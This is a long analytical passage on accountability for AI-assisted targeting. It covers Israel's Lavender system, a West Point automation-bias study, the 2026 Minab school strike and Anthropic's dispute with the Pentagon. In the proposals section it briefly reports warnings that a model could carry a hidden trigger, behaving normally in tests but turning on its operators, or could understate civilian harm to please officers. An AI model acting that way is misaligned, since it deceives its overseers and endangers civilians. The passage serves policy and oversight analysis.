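Kahn and colleagues conclude, in a footnote citing this investigation, that the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders would accept. They are right to stress the commanders' choices, but the Post's reporting does not rule out the 20-second check. One of its sources said that at times the only confirmation required was that the target was male, the same check Abraham's officer described. The two explanations also overlap, because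 a review is shorter when the commander asks for less evidence.

The pressure for more targets came from the top. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) retells an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff reported that the army had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November, the army said it had attacked 15,000.

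Commanders who approved strikes also had poor information. The Post reports that senior officers could not tell from their intelligence summaries whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. One unit estimated how many people remained in an area by counting the phones that connected to a nearby mast and dividing by the usual population. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the software showed a green light and the building could go to a commander for a decision. Suppose 100 people normally live there and 40 have stayed, 20 of them children without phones. The count gives 20 per cent and a green light, but the true figure is 40 per cent, and a commander who sees only the light cannot discover the mistake.

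Since 2024 more testimony has emerged, but the public still has no access to the system. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that nobody outside can fully judge the claims unless the military opens its systems. In *‘NAZA’* (September 2026), Abraham and Szor introduced their documentary of the same name, based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. They conclude that the mass killing of civilians was deliberate policy. Abraham had already used some of these interviews in earlier articles, so the film is only partly new evidence.

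Grobman (2026), in *NAZA’s allegation of a system*, objects that the film mistakes part of the targeting process for the whole. In his view, intelligence and casualty estimates were inputs to decisions that others made. If so, the commanders who made those decisions should explain them. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that found that Lavender breached humanitarian law.

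### Who answers for the mistakes that get through

Suppose a system recommends 1,000 people and is correct for 90 per cent of them, so 100 recommendations are wrong. If reviewers catch half of the mistakes and reject nobody wrongly, they approve 950 people, including 50 who should not be on the list.

Now suppose a commander runs short of targets and lowers the threshold. The system adds 500 people with weaker evidence against them, 200 of whom are not militants. The list has 1,500 names and 300 mistakes, and reviewers who are as careful as before let 150 of the mistakes through. At the old threshold, only 100 would have got through even if the reviewers had approved every name.

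The army's 90 per cent figure is also less reliable than it sounds. If the sample contained 300 people, the margin of sampling error is about 3.4 percentage points either way, which means between 66 and 134 mistakes per 1,000. The figure also measures affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than fighting for it. A source who worked with the data team told Abraham that the training data included some civil defence workers as operatives. Accuracy at one threshold doesn't establish accuracy at a lower one, so the army needed a new sample each time it changed the threshold.

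The reviewer should answer for mistakes that a careful check would have found, provided he had the time and evidence to make one. An officer who skips a required second source is at fault, but one with only 20 seconds and a voice recording cannot learn that a man has borrowed his cousin's phone. Whoever decided that a male voice was enough should answer for that death, and for most of the 50 if reviewers worked under such a rule. In Simpson and Müller's terms, that person set the tolerance and has to defend it.

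Kahn and colleagues make a similar distinction. They attribute errors to senior decisions about how to run the organisation, not to automation bias in the operator, when procedures instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Abraham's sources said the army essentially asked them to treat Lavender's output as an order. If their account is right, the Lavender case provides little evidence about whether people trust machines too readily, because the reviewers had little choice.

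One officer defended the practice to Abraham by saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument, since grieving analysts also make mistakes. To test it, the army would need the error rate of its own analysts on the same people, and neither Abraham nor the Post reports that rate.

Better reviewers would also have left most of the danger to civilians in place. Two of Abraham's sources said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative, though the IDF denies that it judged strikes by category. At a limit of 15, the 950 approved strikes could kill up to 14,250 civilians without breaking the rule, nearly all of them beside someone the system had identified correctly. That figure is a maximum, not an estimate of deaths, but a reviewer who checked only identities would have had no reason to stop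 those strikes.

### The West Point experiment

In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn gave the same instructions to 9,000 adults in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia, then observed what they did with a machine's advice. According to a summary of the study by Kahn and colleagues, people who knew a little about AI tended to be overconfident in it, while those who knew more judged it more accurately.

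In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment at West Point. They invited 529 cadets, and 236 completed it. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures without a time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then completed ten trials, five easier and five harder, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden.

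After each first answer, most participants saw advice from an AI system or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still in testing and training, and they randomized whether the advice was right. Participants could then keep or change their answer. In the control trials, they received no advice and could not change their answer.

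| Result | Cadets | Public | Trials counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer (summary figures) | 14% | 23% | All trials with advice: 2,072 and 6,254 |
| Changed their answer (comparison of advisers) | 6.5% | 11.6% | No denominator given |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% | Easier trials with AI advice, right or wrong: 516 and 1,592 |
| Followed wrong AI advice (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% | Easier trials in which the AI advice was wrong |
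| Did not switch after right AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% | Easier trials with AI advice, right or wrong: 516 and 1,592 |

The switching rates in one set are about twice those in the other, and Kahn and colleagues do not explain why. In both sets, cadets changed their answers about 60 per cent as often as the public.

The model estimates are the most useful measure of automation bias. They exclude trials in which the advice was right, since nobody could have followed wrong advice in those, and they adjust for practice scores, knowledge of AI, age and sex. The lower figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent include those trials. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the estimates are 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

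Kahn and colleagues call the last row algorithm aversion, and conclude that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. But the row seems to include people who had already answered correctly and so had nothing to change when the AI agreed with them. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer. The 44 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that cadets distrust AI.

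### What the cadets' results mean for a reviewer

Before they saw any advice, the cadets got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right, while the public got 52 per cent, which is close to guessing. Someone who is guessing has a good reason to take advice. The statistical adjustment for practice scores partly corrects for this difference in skill, but a score on five pictures is a rough measure.

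Skill also matters because reviewers who make the same mistake as the AI have no reason to reconsider, and the automation-bias rate doesn't count these cases. Suppose cadets review 100 wrong recommendations and do as well as they did in practice. They would start with the wrong answer in 23 cases and give up a right answer in about 8 more, so about 31 mistakes would get through. The same calculation for the public gives 48 plus 18, or 66. These figures are rough, and time pressure would probably make them worse, but they suggest that an army should worry at least as much about whether reviewers can do the task as about whether they trust the machine.

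Cadets are also not serving commanders. They took a survey of about 12 minutes for a little course credit, and their mistakes harmed no one. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and many people first used AI chatbots between those dates. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft from its shape takes no knowledge of technology, which is true, but attitudes to a machine's advice could still have changed. The public sample also came from nine countries. The researchers accept that, as a result, the experiment cannot show that West Point's training caused the difference.

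The researchers measured automation bias only in the easier trials, where people could check the advice against the picture. They left out the harder trials because a hidden feature could make the advice impossible to verify. If the officers' account is right, Lavender's reviewers were closer to the position of people in the harder trials, because they had nothing comparable to check the advice against. The experiment also did not test what happens when a system misses a target and gives no warning.

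### How an overstated test result spreads

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the researchers told them the adviser had been "extensively" tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they were told testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference to them. The public switched at almost the same rate in both conditions, 11.7 and 11.4 per cent.

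Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and an officer should rely more on a system that has passed thorough tests. But in the experiment the description was unrelated to accuracy, because the researchers chose right and wrong advice at random for both kinds of adviser. The cadets gave more weight to advice that was no better, and they could not have known this. An officer who receives a summary of somebody else's tests could not know it either.

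Suppose a developer claims that a system is right 98 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 90. Officers who receive 1,000 recommendations expect 20 mistakes when there are 100. They spend less time checking so that they can do other work, and they catch a fifth of the mistakes instead of the half they would have caught had they known the true figure. As a result, 80 mistakes get through instead of 50. The officers acted sensibly on what they knew. The person who signed the claim should answer for the additional 30 mistakes, as should any official who passed the claim on without checking it.

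Even an accurate test result can weaken human review. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a system improves from 90 to 98 per cent accuracy, its mistakes in 1,000 decisions fall from 100 to 20. If its reviewers used to catch half of the mistakes but relax until they catch only one in ten, the number that get through falls from 50 to 18. Almost all of that improvement comes from the machine, and human approval adds very little because the reviewers catch only two mistakes.

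An officer therefore needs more than a single score. For Lavender, a useful statement would have included the sample size, the threshold in force, the definition of a Hamas operative and the date. With these, an officer could have seen that the result no longer applied once the threshold changed.

### Proposals to make approval meaningful

In their memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend extending Directive 3000.09 to American decision-support software, funding research on its reliability and security, setting standards for buying it, and training the people who use it.

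The extended directive would require the chain of command to name one accountable person for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. Operators would have to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage, and the system would have to keep logs and a readable record of its reasoning. Naming someone would help investigators, but if that person is the officer who had 20 seconds to review the target, the rule would create another moral crumple zone. The record should also name whoever set the threshold and the time allowed for review. The directive should also define "carefully", for example by requiring two independent sources for each person targeted.

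Readable reasoning could help an investigator more than it helps the reviewer. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that overly simple or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that the best designs make people verify the output for themselves. A reviewer would do better with the intercepted call and the drone picture than with a fluent summary of both.

The research money would pay for more testing, including stress tests in realistic simulations, and for protection against tampering. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that an enemy could alter a model so that it behaves normally in tests and acts against its operators only when a particular trigger appears. They also worry about models that produce the answers officers want, for example by understating civilian harm. A reviewer could hardly detect either fault from a single recommendation, so testers and engineers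 have to look for both.

Under the buying standards, suppliers would have to show that a system resists manipulation and reliably follows its operators' intent. They could also have to declare the limits of its interpretability. The training would cover commanders and technical staff as well as operators. The cadets' results are encouraging but do not prove that training works.

A command could also test its own reviewers. It could mix 40 recommendations it knows are wrong into every 1,000 and measure what share the reviewers catch, blocking any they approve from reaching a weapon. It could have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation, as the cadets did.

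Human review takes time. Yossi Sariel, who led Israel's signals intelligence unit, wrote that people were a "human bottleneck" in choosing targets. Blaise Misztal, of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, told the Post that the faster Israel finds and removes enemy capabilities, the shorter the war and the fewer the casualties. This argument for speed is strong when a missile is in the air but weaker when the target is a junior militant at home with his family, even allowing for the risk that he leaves before the review ends.

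Software also saves far more time than a human check takes. A former Israeli officer told the Post that image recognition had cut a week's search for buried rockets to 30 minutes. If that week was 40 working hours, an hour of human checking would use up about 2.5 per cent of the time saved.

The Post puts the staff of Israel's target centre at about 300. If all of them had only reviewed Lavender's 37,000 names, each soldier would have needed about six hours at three minutes per name. At five hours per name, each would have needed 617 hours, or about 51 twelve-hour shifts. Reviewers could not choose between the two rates, because their commanders decided how many targets the air force needed by the morning.

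## The strike on the Minab school in 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the town of Minab during morning lessons. American staff preparing target lists for a possible war had had years to find out what the building was for. They had far more time than Lavender's reviewers, who sometimes had seconds to decide whether a stranger belonged to an armed group.

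Nobody has published a final count of the dead. A UN fact-finding mission reported on 17 September that the strike killed at least 156 people, most of them children (YAC News, *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab*, 2026). Iranian state media give 168 (Associated Press, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, 2026), and the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) gave at least 175 in March. The mission's figure is the safest minimum because its investigators checked interviews against satellite images, videos and remains of the munitions. A commentary on the American law and policy site Just Security calls the strike's civilian death toll the largest of any single US attack since 1991.

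Accounts also differ on how many missiles hit the school itself. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from March, counts three, while the UN mission counts two. Both report that children moved to another part of the building after the first explosion and that a later missile struck them there.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and the base next door was a lawful target. Between 2013 and 2016 the Iranians fenced the building off, removed the watchtowers and opened three public entrances. They painted the walls blue and pink and marked out a sports field. Commercial satellite pictures showed these changes, and the school had had an online presence for years.

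The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, still classified the building as part of the base. This classification was about ten years out of date. According to Just Security, officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, used it to produce target coordinates without checking it against current images.

The Decoder, drawing on reporting by the Los Angeles Times and Bloomberg, writes that the military missed a note saying the site was a school. It also describes flaws in the DIA's target database, MIDB, and delays in moving to a newer one, MARS. The agency did not directly address those flaws but described its analysts' work as thorough. Separately, three sources told CNN that senior officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly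 Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

Several people should have checked the entry before the strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual procedure, based on interviews with former military leaders. Central Command keeps a list of fixed targets, built up over decades, which military lawyers scrutinise. Reviewers look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software that compares old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this comparison at Minab.

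These checks may all have relied on the same entry, which would make them weaker than their number suggests. Suppose each of three reviewers catches 70 per cent of out-of-date targets. If they work from separate evidence, all three will miss the same mistake in fewer than 3 cases out of 100 (0.3³ = 0.027), but if they all trust one classification, they may all miss it in 30. A lawyer who reads "naval base" in the file and confirms that naval bases are lawful targets has not checked what the building is used for.

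### What the Maven Smart System does with a target

The Pentagon's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System. The American company Palantir supplies it and built it on Gotham, a platform Palantir also sells to police forces and businesses. Staff plan strikes by clicking and dragging on one screen, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes. Maven can suggest and rank targets, and help choose munitions and calculate the fuel needed. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for it.

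Maven's known weakness in recognising objects in images probably had nothing to do with the Minab strike. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), the Military Times article that reported the low accuracy in March, also quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who said that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of all targets because the rest are camouflaged. The school was not camouflaged, and the Americans had its position right but were wrong about its use.

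For a fixed site already on file, this kind of software starts from the file's contents. If the file is wrong and the program does not check it against anything else, the program displays the mistake beside a ranking and a recommended weapon. Just Security warns that this could give an old error "a false aura of analytical confidence". An officer who would have questioned a ten-year-old paper file may not question the same information in a list the computer updated that morning.

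### What is acknowledged, what officials have said in private, and what critics infer

The American government has acknowledged very little. President Trump at first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Hegseth said that the United States would not "deliberately target" a school, according to Lawfare. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and that people approved the strike, according to a summary of his remarks in *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, by the news aggregator Particle.news. The remarks, as summarised, do not reveal what any program did with this particular building.

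Officials who spoke anonymously have gone much further. In March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, and that officials attributed the strike to ordinary human error rather than new technology. A person familiar with the targeting and a US official confirmed the inquiry's direction to The Washington Post (2026), which said the probable cause was an intelligence error on the target list. Two sources who spoke to Reuters (2026) also pointed to outdated targeting data. Albergotti's sources also blamed human analysts, and he argued that AI would have been unlikely to miss the school, since even an internet search turned it up.

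In September Bloomberg reported a different emphasis, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased internal review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to the administration, relays the finding that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed to the strike, which killed at least 123 children. *Провал разведки и технологий* ("Failure of Intelligence and Technology"; Калинин, 2026), a Russian-language summary of the same investigation, names Maven as the AI system the Pentagon used. Erfan's headline overstates the finding, because the officials listed AI as one of four factors and the Pentagon has published nothing.

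The March and September accounts are more compatible than their headlines suggest. The March sources mainly explained where the mistake came from, a human classification that nobody had updated. Bloomberg's sources also explained why no one caught it. But both groups had interests to protect. People who built or championed targeting software would rather blame the analysts, and analysts who lost colleagues would rather blame the cuts and the software.

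The cuts are well documented. In 2022 the Pentagon launched the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response strategy, under which planners were to map where civilians were and analyse the risk to them before an attack. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials told her that its policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the past year. That is plausible for Minab, because a team whose job was to find schools near targets would have had a reason to search for this one. But the officials were predicting what an office that no longer existed would have done, and some of them may have worked there.

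Critics outside government infer a larger role for AI. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, but argues that AI moved it into decisions at unprecedented speed and scale while leaving fewer chances to verify it. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls AI's part in the strike unclear, but also refers to an AI-generated target list to which somebody had added the school. Albergotti instead describes a list that people compiled over decades. Both accounts could be partly right if software assembled the first day's strikes from the older list, but no published evidence shows that it did.

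### How to find out whether the software contributed

With current data, Maven would probably have been harmless at Minab, because a correct entry would have kept the school off the target list. But the software may still have contributed to the disaster, even if the old classification was necessary for it, because the speed of the process may have removed the check that would have stopped the strike.

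The system's logs are the first evidence to look for. They should show whether an officer added the school as a target by hand or Maven proposed it, and what the reviewers saw when they opened the target. If the screen displayed "last verified 2013" in red and an officer clicked past it, the fault lies mainly with the officer or with whoever set the pace of review. If the screen gave no date and left out the note about the school, the system's design contributed. The logs should also show how long each reviewer spent, since a four-second review would mean something very different from a forty-minute one.

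Investigators could then rerun the process with 100 out-of-date sites in a copy of the target database. Two similar groups of analysts would review it, one using Maven at wartime speed and the other using the older, slower method. If the slower group caught 60 of the 100 and the Maven group caught 20, the software, or the pace that came with it, would account for the 40 additional misses. If both groups caught 20, the analysts would probably have missed the school anyway, and Albergotti's sources would be right. A third group could use Maven at the slower pace, to separate the effect of the software from the effect of speed.

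AI might also have prevented the strike. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want software to cross-check each site against public services such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a person for review. A simple program could detect a school's name at the coordinates of a "naval base", and an expiry date on each entry would have been even simpler. If Maven could have cross-checked sites and nobody asked for it, the office that wrote the requirements is responsible for the omission.

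### The duty to verify a target

Trumbull (2026) cautions in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that the law cannot give the public the quick clarity it wants after an attack kills civilians. One reason is that the law contains several separate tests, and an attack can fail one and pass another.

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on military objectives. Under Additional Protocol I, an object counts as one if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The building's use in 2012 is therefore irrelevant. When in doubt about a place that normally serves civilians, such as a school, the attacker must presume it is civilian.

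The rule of precaution requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Just Security treats both rules as customary law, which binds every state. What is feasible depends on the time and resources available, so a crew with a missile approaching may do less checking than a planning staff in peacetime.

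On the known facts, this is the easiest breach to establish. The school was at a fixed location, and nothing prevented the Americans from photographing it. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded within two weeks that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The best reply is that the list was enormous. If it held 10,000 fixed sites and an analyst needed ten minutes to compare each with a recent picture and a public map, the work would take about 1,670 hours, or roughly four weeks for ten analysts. That looks feasible for a list that Central Command had maintained for decades.

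American lawyers can make a stronger argument about distinction. The United States holds that an attacker complies with this rule if he reasonably and in good faith believes that the target is lawful. This standard protects commanders who act on the best information they have. But the argument still depends on verification, because a belief based on a ten-year-old entry is reasonable only if it was reasonable not to update the entry.

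In *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (Boothby, 2026), the blog's host asks why the Iranians would put a school beside a military base. Admiral Crowe blamed Iran on similar grounds after the Vincennes shot down the airliner. Putting a school next to a naval base does endanger the children, and that might matter if they had died in an attack on the base. But the UN mission found that the school was "the intended point of impact" and that no missile had gone astray.

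### Individual liability and the state of mind it requires

To convict someone of a war crime, a prosecutor must prove a guilty state of mind as well as a breach of the law of war. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to attack civilian objects "intentionally", and normally requires both intent and knowledge. The United States has not joined this treaty either, though it influences how US allies interpret the law. An officer who sincerely thought the building was a barracks did not intend to attack a school, even if he was careless. Just Security concluded in March that the facts then known fell well short of a war crime.

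The UN mission took the opposite view in September, finding "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and at a sports complex in Lamerd. *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026) explains that the mission based the Minab finding on a reckless failure to verify the target. Recklessness means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead anyway, while negligence means failing to notice a risk that a careful person would have noticed. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether recklessness is enough for this crime and partly about whether anyone was reckless.

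The mission's case has gaps. Its phrase "intended point of impact" establishes where the missiles were aimed, not that anyone meant to kill children. An indiscriminate attack is usually one that the attacker does not direct at a specific military target, but these missiles hit a specific building that the Americans apparently took to be military. Recklessness depends on what particular people knew, and the evidence YAC News lists for the UN report includes no records from American headquarters. Rona thinks the mission could have said more to make its conclusion convincing.

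CNN's reporting could fill the last gap, which is evidence of intent. If senior officials were repeatedly warned that their intelligence was years old and chose not to re-verify it, they knew that some of their targets might no longer be military, though not necessarily that this one was a school. A prosecutor would argue that the general warning was enough, since anyone who fires at hundreds of unverified sites must expect to hit civilians at some of them. A defence lawyer would answer that every target list contains some old information and that intent has to concern the building the missile hit. The missed note matters because it was specific. An officer who read it and went ahead would be in serious trouble. If nobody opened it in the database, it would mainly be evidence against the people who designed and maintained the database.

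The later missiles raise the same issue. After the first explosion, the school's principal phoned parents, so people in Minab knew that children had survived inside. The Americans may have programmed all the missiles in advance, in which case nobody had a chance to reconsider. But if an officer watched the first impact before releasing another missile, what he could see on his screen is crucial.

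American law offers two other routes. The federal war crimes statute covers murder and the intentional infliction of serious injury, but exempts collateral damage and lawful attacks, and lets the Secretaries of Defense and State give their views on a prosecution. According to Just Security, a more realistic route is Article 92 of the military's criminal code, which punishes dereliction of duty. A prosecutor would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed to perform it, either deliberately or through negligence, but would not have to prove that anyone intended to hit a school.

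American targeting doctrine requires current data, but it is difficult to hold a particular person to that requirement. Article 92 applies only to uniformed personnel, so it does not cover a civilian analyst at the DIA or an engineer at Palantir. A junior officer who copied the coordinates could answer that his superiors had told everyone to skip the re-verification. If that is true, the superior who gave the instruction is a much better candidate for the charge, and court-martialing the junior officer could produce another moral crumple zone.

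### Command responsibility

Command responsibility makes a commander criminally liable for crimes he did not order. A prosecutor must prove that the commander had effective control over the people who committed them, had the required knowledge, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the crimes or have them punished.

Control is the simplest element. The officers who prepared the strike worked for Central Command, so its commander could have ordered them to check every fixed target or not to strike based on information from before a certain date. Palantir had no such authority over anyone in the chain of command, regardless of what its software did.

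Knowledge is harder to prove, and the standard depends on who is on trial. According to Just Security's March analysis, a commander must have known of the violation or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it. But Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies that wording to civilian superiors, such as a defence secretary. For a military commander, it is enough that he "should have known". An admiral who ignored warnings about old intelligence would therefore be more exposed than the analysis suggests.

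To convict the commander, a court must still find that he knew, or had reason to know, that his forces were committing crimes or about to commit them. If every officer below him honestly mistook the school for part of the base, there may have been no crime for him to prevent, and without one the charge fails, however careless he was. If the UN mission is right that a reckless strike was a war crime, then his subordinates did commit a crime, and the ignored warnings become evidence against him.

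The third element still applies after the attack, because a commander must also have crimes investigated and punished. A commander who learned that his staff had committed a crime and then withheld the evidence from the authorities could be liable for that alone. But if the strike was a mistake and not a crime, a commander who withholds the report may be obstructing accountability without being a war criminal.

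### What the state owes

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, so if the strike broke the rules on distinction or precaution, the United States owes reparation even if no individual is ever charged. Amnesty International UK says the families have rights to truth, justice, restitution, rehabilitation and compensation. The UN mission's experts also called for reparations.

Washington can contest this by citing its good-faith standard, under which a reasonable mistake would break no rule. It can also pay without conceding the point, as it did for the families of the Iran Air passengers, who waited almost eight years. Such a payment would help the people of Minab, but it would not require anyone to explain how a school stayed on the list.

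States must also investigate credible allegations that their forces broke the law. Both international law and the Pentagon's own rules impose this duty on the United States, and it applies whether or not the president accepts that American missiles hit the school. Because the government holds almost all the relevant evidence, the other duties have little effect if it fails to investigate.

### Investigations, publication and the suppliers

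The Pentagon opened an inquiry and in March gave it to a general from outside Central Command. An unnamed official told NPR that the general's task was to establish "not if this happened, but how this mistake happened". Investigators interviewed service members who had taken part in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike on Minab* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV, reports that officials involved in the inquiry said the Americans had known within hours that their own forces were responsible.

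The general submitted a first version of the report in April and Central Command then held on to it, according to members of Congress cited in a CNN article that Egypt Independent republished. The general came from outside the command that carried out the strike, an improvement on the Vincennes inquiry, but the command still controlled what happened to the findings. CNN also reported that the Pentagon had delayed a separate intelligence review of the strike. The DIA's director had lost his job after an earlier agency assessment, of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, contradicted the president's claims and reached the press, so analysts who remember that have a reason not to volunteer bad news.

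Congress has asked about the strike but has not received the Pentagon's report. In March, more than 120 Democratic members wrote to Hegseth to ask about the use of AI in the Iran strikes and whether the Pentagon would investigate the attack on the school as a war crime. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that on 13 July lawmakers demanded the Pentagon publish its findings. Two weeks earlier, Frankel (2026) had pointed out in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* how much remained unexplained about the deadliest reported strike of the war.

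By mid-September the administration had neither directly accepted responsibility nor released the findings. A White House spokesperson responded to the UN report by accusing the Human Rights Council of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades", and the State Department said it gave the report's findings no credibility. The report is not binding, though prosecutors could eventually use it in international courts.

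The suppliers have faced little formal scrutiny. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran, and pointed to the person who makes the final decision. He may well have been telling the truth, because a company whose model runs inside Palantir's product on classified networks may be unable to see what officers ask it. But if the supplier cannot see how the military uses the product and the military will not describe it, neither can learn from the other's mistakes. Palantir should have to say whether Maven displays the age of a target's classification, and whether the Pentagon ever asked for that feature.

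Nobody seems to have asked the people who tested Maven such a question either. The Pentagon's test offices could say whether anyone tried the system with out-of-date entries, and what the reviewers did with them. If somebody ran that test and reported a problem, the case would resemble the Patriot case, in which testers had found the fault years before the deaths. If nobody ran it, the officials who approved the system for use should have to explain why.

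As of early December 2026, the general's report apparently remains unpublished, and no court-martial, dismissal or payment to the families over the strike is publicly known. A two-part analysis of American accountability appeared on 17 and 18 November, in Just Security's *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (2026) and Amann and Dannenbaum's *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* (2026). Lawyers outside the government are still examining the case, but the government holds the evidence that would show whether the mistake was negligent or reckless, including the warnings, the note and the logs.

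## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on use

The American government broke with Anthropic the day before the missiles hit the school in Minab. Government planners were using the company's model, Claude, but Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use it for two purposes. Two courts have since ruled on the government's response, one for the company and one against it.

### The two excluded uses

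The fullest public account of the negotiations is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Their terms permitted uses that the commercial terms did not, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the Pentagon asked Claude.

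In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two. Hegseth then extended the demand to all AI suppliers. In his AI strategy of January 2026, he called for models free of supplier usage limits that could restrict lawful military applications, and ordered staff to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. Under this rule, the limits on use are set by the law as the department's own lawyers interpret it. The rule makes no exception for a limit that a supplier sets because its product is unreliable.

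*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gave different reasons for the two exclusions. On surveillance, Anthropic's chief executive argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He did not object to autonomous weapons in principle and thought they might prove critical to national defence, but he wrote that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to run them. According to Amodei, the department did not accept his offer to work with it to make these systems more reliable.

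### The deadline and the government's measures

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the new wording. Otherwise the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on the 26th, pointing out that the department was threatening to treat his company as a danger to national security while also treating its product as essential.

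On the afternoon of the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave departments like the Pentagon six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal paperwork, dated 3 March, relied on two procurement laws. Two days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove the products.

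In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) replied that operational decisions belong to the military and that his two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. He offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the transition and said the company would sue.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The law she examined defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She held that the law concerns covert acts, and that a company does not commit sabotage by openly insisting on a contract term.

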